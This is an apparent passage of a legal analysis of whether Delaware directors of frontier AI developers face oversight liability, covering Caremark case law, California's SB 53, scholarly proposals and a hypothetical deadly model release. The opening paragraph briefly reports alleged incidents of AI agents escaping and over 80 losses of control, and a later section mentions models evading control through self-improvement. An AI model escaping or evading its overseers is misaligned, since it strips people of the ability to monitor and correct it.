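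An existing stockholder who sought to inspect the board's minutes would probably succeed under the low standard that the Delaware Supreme Court applied to Amazon's stockholder. California's allegations are still mostly untested, but OpenAI has acknowledged the intrusion and, according to Bonta, more than 80 losses of control. The minutes and committee papers should show whether the directors discussed test environments before July and what they were told about the agents that had already escaped. Bonta has complained that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. A stockholder has a much narrower right to documents than Bonta does, but might still learn more about the board than Bonta has so far made public.

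## What turns a safety risk into a compliance risk

A stockholder who sues OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face intrusion will have to identify a law that the company broke and show what the directors knew about it. A safety risk becomes a compliance risk when a binding rule requires the company to do something about it, but compliance covers only the required step. If a statute requires a developer to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and to publish the result, skipping the test is illegal, but releasing a model that did badly on it may still be a business decision.

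### What separates the claims that survived

None of the five main Delaware cases reached trial, so the table mostly gives the facts as the stockholders alleged them.

| Case | Danger | Binding law | What the board had in place | What the board knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Citigroup* (2009) | Losses on subprime mortgages | None that the stockholders said the bank broke | A risk committee that met about once a month | Public signs of a worsening market | Oversight claim dismissed |
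| *Massey* (2011) | Mine explosions | Federal and state mine safety law | A safety committee with quarterly reports | The company's criminal record and repeated violations | Judge expected the claim to survive dismissal; stockholders lost the right to sue after a merger |
| *Marchand* (2019) | Listeria in ice cream | Food safety law | No committee, schedule or required reports on food safety | Almost nothing before the recall | Survived; settled for $60 million |
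| *Boeing* (2021) | Airplane crashes | Aviation safety law | An audit committee that did not discuss the 737 MAX's safety | The first crash and press reports about its cause | Survived; settled for $237.5 million |
| *SolarWinds* (2022) | A hacked software update | None on how to secure the software | Two committees, with one clear briefing in 26 months | General warnings, but not the weak password | Dismissed; affirmed on appeal |

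Binding law governed the danger in the three of these cases where judges thought the claim strong enough to proceed. In the other two, stockholders could not point to a violation. Looking more widely, Bubb and Cohen (2026) found in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* that every claim over a missing reporting system to survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware has concerned legal compliance.

But many claims fail even though the company broke the law. *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) describes a claim against the directors of Duke Energy, a power company whose ruptured pipe sent coal ash and toxic wastewater into the Dan River. Duke pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanors under the Clean Water Act and paid more than $100 million. The Delaware Supreme Court still ruled for the directors in 2017. Management had given the board presentations on the environmental problems, and the majority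 took these as evidence that the board was trying to fix the problems. Chief Justice Strine dissented because he thought the complaint described a board that had accepted a business strategy of flouting environmental law.

So stockholders need both a violation and evidence that the directors either made no effort to learn about violations of that kind or knew about one and let it continue. The majority in Duke and Strine agreed on that test but disagreed about what the presentations showed.

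Claims against the directors of Massey and Boeing succeeded even though both companies had a committee, so having one doesn't distinguish successful claims from failed ones. What courts expect of the committee seems to depend on whether the law governs the risk. Bubb and Cohen observe that the board needs a system aimed at the particular risk when it is a central compliance risk, while a general risk committee is enough for a business risk. If a statute had specified how SolarWinds must secure its software, committees that said almost nothing might not have been enough to protect its directors.

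The importance of the risk doesn't distinguish the cases either. Mortgages were central to Citigroup's losses, and Vice Chancellor Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds. When Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors in 2023, he explained that a stockholder doesn't strictly have to prove that a risk was central to the business. When a risk is central, a judge can infer bad faith from the lack of a reporting system. For a less important risk, the stockholder needs other evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

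Some factors always occurred together in these cases, so the cases cannot show which one mattered. Blue Bell's and SolarWinds' directors were about equally ignorant of the danger, but only SolarWinds' directors won. Blue Bell was subject to food safety law and had no food safety committee, whereas SolarWinds had relevant committees but was not subject to a comparable law. A ruling on a company with neither such a law nor such a committee would help, but Delaware courts do not seem to have issued one involving a comparable danger.

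The effects of deaths and binding law are just as hard to separate. People died in all three cases where the claim was strong and in neither of the others. The claim in *Clovis* survived without relying on physical harm, but no claim in a Delaware case has survived because a product was deadly when no law covered the danger. Legislatures usually regulate products that kill people, so judges have had little chance to consider such a claim. Frontier models are unusual because they might cause mass casualties, yet few laws limit their release.

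### The case for keeping the line

A board has authority to accept business risk but not lawbreaking. Directors warned about a bad investment may lawfully keep it, but directors who learn that the company is breaking the law must stop it and can choose only how. This is the best argument for treating the two kinds of warning differently, and it holds even if judges are good at estimating risk.

Miller (2010) also argues, in *The Board's Duty to Monitor Risk After Citigroup*, that stockholders can rarely prove directors knew they were failing to monitor a risk. If courts stopped requiring knowledge, the claim would be for carelessness, and most public companies' charters already protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. If the legislature also removed that protection, judges would have to decide what reporting system the board should have built, including whether its benefits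 justified its cost. Miller thinks this would amount to repealing the business judgment rule.

The argument is convincing when directors are merely careless, but it does not rule out liability for a board that deliberately refuses to hear about a deadly risk. Such a board acts knowingly, so exculpation would not protect it, and a judge could see that the board wanted no reporting system without having to design a better one. Miller himself reads *Citigroup* as leaving business risk claims possible, because Chancellor Chandler applied the ordinary oversight test to the facts instead of dismissing the whole category.

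### Risk management and compliance as one task

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, argued soon after *Citigroup* that the law had no good reason to exclude business risk from oversight claims. His paper *Caremark and enterprise risk management* (2009) lists failure to comply with the law among a company's operational risks, alongside fraud, human error and bad business models. A company has to identify each of these risks and decide how to prevent it. Bainbridge concluded that risk management and legal compliance "differ only in degree and not in kind", and that stockholders should be able to bring oversight claims over either.

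This does not mean that the two are impossible to tell apart. Bainbridge thought three of the differences mattered enough for courts to modify the test for claims that don't involve legal compliance:

- Methods of risk management are still developing.
- The benefits of a risk management program are less certain.
- Managing risk is hard to separate from taking it, which is how companies make money.

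All of these apply to frontier AI. A food company can use an established test for listeria, while AI developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They may not know whether another month of testing would find anything. They also earn revenue by releasing capable models, which are the ones most likely to be dangerous. Bainbridge's approach would therefore let stockholders sue over an unregulated model, but it would give judges several reasons to be lenient with the board.

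Bainbridge (2021), in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight*, opposed extending the *Caremark* doctrine to environmental, social and governance goals, including those that companies adopt by choice. The same objection would apply to a claim based only on an AI developer's voluntary promise to the White House.

### Oversight as obedience to law

Pollman, also a law professor, better explains what Delaware judges do. She argues that the doctrine mainly enforces obedience to law, because corporate law would lose public support if it let directors ignore other laws. Oversight claims let judges respond to the worst violations without taking over regulators' work.

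The difference between business risk and compliance risk is whether the company breaks the law, not how much harm it does. Pollman contrasts a bank that takes enormous lawful risks with a startup that knowingly ignores regulations. The startup's directors could be liable and the bank's would not be, even if the startup benefited society and the bank damaged it. Applied to AI, her account implies that directors who knowingly skip a required test on a fairly safe model are more exposed to liability than directors who lawfully release a dangerous one.

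Pollman thinks courts should hold directors liable if they took part in wrongdoing, were willfully ignorant of violations, or knew that their compliance efforts were inadequate. This standard would help stockholders of a developer whose board knew its safety team was too small to do the tests its framework promised, but not if the framework promised no tests.

Bubb and Cohen think the doctrine has a second purpose, protecting investors from inattentive managers, and that combining the two has weakened both. Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, which had no chief risk officer for eight months while rising interest rates threatened its bonds. Holding those bonds was lawful, so a Delaware oversight claim would probably have failed. The claim might have survived if its directors had been equally inattentive to employee fraud.

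They also reject the idea that the danger of hindsight bias justifies distinguishing business risk from legal compliance risk. Designing a compliance system requires choices about staff, priorities and cost, just as designing a risk system does. If judges can review compliance systems without too much hindsight, they can review risk systems too. This argument is most persuasive when a board had no system at all, because a judge can see that without deciding how much risk the company should have taken.

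Bubb and Cohen would replace the present doctrine with two duties. The first would require boards to monitor serious business risks, with liability for gross negligence unless the company's charter removed it. The second would require a reasonable effort to comply with any law that forbids conduct, however little that law matters to the company's profits. They distinguish these laws from ones that only put a price on conduct, such as a tax on each ton of pollution. SB 53 would count as a prohibition even though its maximum penalty is small, because a low fine does not mean that a company may break the law as long as it pays.

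The proposal would make it easier to sue over a broken safety framework. But courts would still defer to informed business decisions, so directors who learned everything they could about a deadly model and lawfully released it would still be protected.

### Counting harm to outsiders

An argument by Claire Hill, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, comes closer to covering that release. In *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she notes that the most successful oversight claims involved vivid harm to other people, such as plane crashes and tainted food, which then badly damaged the company. She suggests this combination could be the reason for the doctrine. If so, directors should have to monitor that kind of risk whether or not a law covers it.

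Hill recognizes that fear of liability might discourage useful risk-taking and drive away good directors. She replies that courts would review only the board's process, so a board that considered the danger carefully would avoid liability. She also expects the change to work mostly through judges' statements about how directors should behave, and to produce few additional judgments against them. Her argument fits frontier models well because it concerns technologies that develop faster than the law. But her standard would allow a board to release a dangerous model after discussing it thoroughly.

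Delaware judges disagree about how far directors' duties should reflect harm to others. In December 2025 Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a suit against a director who had sexually harassed employees, partly because employment law already provided a remedy. Weeks later, in another sexual misconduct case, Chancellor McCormick declined to follow that ruling and treated employees as company resources that a director must not abuse. According to Bubb and Cohen, McCormick welcomed the wider benefits of legal compliance but wrote that reducing harm to outsiders is "not the purpose of a derivative suit". Even her broader view gives little support to a claim based only on danger to the public.

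### Does SB 53 make model safety a compliance duty?

Stanford Law School's March 2026 post argues that SB 53 turns a safety risk into a compliance risk for the developers it covers. The post is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that produce its successors. A self-improving model may run inside the company for months before any release, but SB 53's duties also cover internal use and the risk that a model evades control. The post concludes that overseeing such a system is now part of a statutory obligation, and that general counsel should present it to the board that way.

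The paper draws that advice from *SolarWinds*. If directors treat self-improvement as a way to cut costs, a later suit will look like one about business risk. If counsel has told them that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and they approve it without demanding controls, stockholders will have much better evidence of bad faith. The advice is sensible, but counsel's description cannot create a law. Telling directors about an existing law only makes it harder for them to say later that they didn't know about it.

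The post includes several caveats:

- *Marchand* involved immediate physical danger in a regulated industry, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software.
- A failure to report to the state does not by itself prove bad faith. Stockholders should treat it as one fact among several.
- A board that counsel never told about SB 53 has a governance problem, but only a board that knew and ignored the Act has a bad faith problem.

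The last caveat slightly understates directors' exposure. A board that never set up any way to learn about its company's main safety statute could still face a claim under the first prong, as Blue Bell's board did.

The post also wrongly attributes SB 53's penalties to California's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces them, as Sarah Abrams, an insurance executive, noted in October 2025. The duty to publish a framework depends on both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, but the post treats the computing threshold as enough.

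Regulating a company does not turn all its dangers into compliance risks. Bubb and Cohen point out that Citigroup was a heavily regulated bank, and Chandler still treated its mortgage losses as business risk. If general regulation were enough, the distinction between business risk and compliance risk would disappear for every regulated company. Stockholders of an AI developer likewise need to identify a particular duty that the company broke. SB 53 creates duties to follow a published framework, report certain incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it does not make model safety as a whole a compliance matter.

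### A worked example

Suppose a Delaware company trains a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations, three times SB 53's threshold. Its tests show that the model gives novices useful help with making a dangerous virus. The company sells only in the United States, and its charter protects directors from paying damages for carelessness. In December 2026 the board approves the model's release. A user makes the virus, and hundreds of people die. The company loses $4 billion in settlements and canceled contracts, and stockholders sue the directors.

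With revenue of $200 million, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so SB 53 does not require it to have a framework. It published the short report that the law does require and said nothing false in it. The directors discussed the test for two hours and decided that the model's safeguards were good enough. A judge would probably dismiss the suit, relying on *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds*.

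The weakest assumption in that prediction is that no other law applied. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a small lab owned by a large company could owe the full set of duties. If the company also sold the model in Europe, the EU AI Act would probably require it to reduce the danger, because the model used 30 times the computing power that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The result would also be less certain if the directors had never discussed the danger, since no Delaware court has decided whether a board may completely ignore a deadly but unregulated risk.

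With revenue of $700 million, the company now needs a framework, in which it has promised that an outside laboratory will test each model for biological risks before release. Management skipped the test to save time. The directors never found out, because they had no safety committee and had never asked for safety reports. An oversight claim against them would probably survive a motion to dismiss under *Marchand*.

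The weakest step in the stockholders' argument is the comparison between SB 53 and food safety law. The directors would say that SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, like the securities guidance that failed to help SolarWinds' stockholders. The stockholders could answer that the Act also requires the company to do what its safety framework promises, and that it entitles directors to see employees' anonymous safety reports every quarter. The stockholders' answer seems better. But if management had followed the framework and published everything required, the stockholders would have no violation to cite, and the case would be much closer to *SolarWinds*.

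The stockholders' case is strongest if the general counsel tells the directors in writing that releasing the model before the outside test required by the company's framework would violate SB 53, and they release it anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar model. Under *Massey*, the directors cannot defend a known violation as a business decision, and exculpation does not cover it.

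The result depends most on how clear the warning was. If counsel said only that California might read the framework differently, the directors could argue, as TransUnion's directors did, that their own interpretation was reasonable. The stockholders would also have to obtain the memo, which attorney-client privilege would normally protect. In 2014, the Delaware Supreme Court let Walmart stockholders see some privileged documents, but they first had to show good cause.

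**Release after the board lawfully weakened the framework.** The same directors receive the same warning, but this time they replace the framework's promise of an outside test with a promise to consider outside advice. They publish the new framework with an honest explanation and release the model the next day. A judge would probably dismiss the suit because the company broke no law.

The finding of good faith is the weakest step. The stockholders would argue that the directors knew the model was dangerous and removed the rule only because it constrained them. A judge looking for the "extreme hypothetical" in which business risk leads to liability might find it here. The directors would reply that they considered the danger openly and acted to keep the company competitive, which is usually enough. Their defense would be weaker if the new framework were so vague that it no longer covered the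 topics SB 53 requires.

The board that amended its framework and the board that ignored its framework released the same model, and the same number of people died. On Pollman's account, the results would differ because only the second board disobeyed the law. Critics could fairly say that SB 53 should not let a developer write the law it has to obey, but a Delaware judge could not fix that without deciding which safety promises a developer has to make.

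### Connecting the violation to the loss

For the company to recover all $4 billion from its directors, stockholders must prove both bad faith and that the breach caused the loss. If the only violation was a missing quarterly summary, the virus would have spread anyway, so the directors would owe the company at most the $1 million penalty and related costs.

A skipped test is easier to connect to the deaths. The stockholders would have to show that:

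- the test would have revealed how much help the model gave,
- the company would have responded by delaying the release or adding safeguards, and
- the user would then have failed to make the virus, or would have done less damage with it.

Each step in the chain can fail. The outside laboratory might have missed the problem. The board went ahead after the company's own tests found it, so the directors could argue that another bad result would not have changed their minds. That argument would look bad in court, but it might be true. The user might also have switched to a competitor's model. If each step were 70 percent likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain would be only about 34 percent likely.

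Causation is simplest when the framework forbids the release. Suppose the company had promised not to release any model that failed a particular test, and this model failed. If the company had kept its promise, the user could not have used the model. The directors' best answer would be that they could have lawfully deleted the promise and released the model a day later. Stockholders could reply that the directors chose not to, perhaps because they did not want to publicly explain the change. No court seems to have considered the directors' argument about an AI framework, but SB 53's loose rules on amending frameworks make it stronger than it would be for an ordinary statute.

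In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court said that courts should not measure recovery narrowly when someone has breached the duty of loyalty. That makes it easier for stockholders to prove the amount of a loss, but they must still connect the loss to the breach. Glasscock's doubts in *SolarWinds* about liability for harm by outside criminals would also matter, because the user who made the virus was an outside criminal.

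Directors might also ask the judge to subtract whatever the company gained from breaking the law. Bubb and Cohen call this the net-loss rule. If an early release earned an extra $1.5 billion before the disaster, the company's net loss would be $2.5 billion. If it earned an extra $50 million and led only to a $1 million penalty, the company would have no net loss, and the directors would owe nothing for a deliberate violation.

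Bubb and Cohen would ignore the gains, because otherwise directors would face the least risk from the most profitable violations. They would still limit damages to losses that the breach caused. Their rule would matter most when a violation produced a fine but no catastrophe. After a catastrophe, proving causation would usually be the larger obstacle, and few directors could pay billions of dollars anyway.

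### Public benefit corporations

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute also requires directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic PBC or OpenAI Group PBC, to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Victims of a dangerous model would seem to belong to that group, but only stockholders can sue under the provision. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

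Damages would also be hard to win on a balancing claim. A failure to balance these interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of exculpation, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The small developer and the developer that lawfully weakened its framework would therefore probably still win if they were public benefit corporations. Their directors could say they had weighed the danger against the model's benefits to science and medicine.

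Public benefit corporation status could help stockholders of a company whose board received no safety reports. If the company's charter committed it to developing AI safely for the public, its directors could hardly deny that safety was central to the business, and they would have trouble explaining how they had balanced the public's interests without any information about the model's dangers. Stockholders could still bring an ordinary oversight claim without meeting the 2 percent requirement, because that claim rests on the duty of loyalty and not on Section 365.

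Public benefit corporation status would change almost nothing for directors who knowingly broke their framework, because they would be acting in bad faith at either kind of company. A Delaware corporation may not break the law even for a good purpose, though a director might argue that an early release served the public benefit, perhaps because the model could speed up vaccine research.

For OpenAI's directors, the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general may matter more than the company's status. If a court treated the agreement's rule against considering profit on safety matters as binding law, directors who knowingly weakened a safeguard just to increase profits could be acting in bad faith, even if SB 53 allowed the change.
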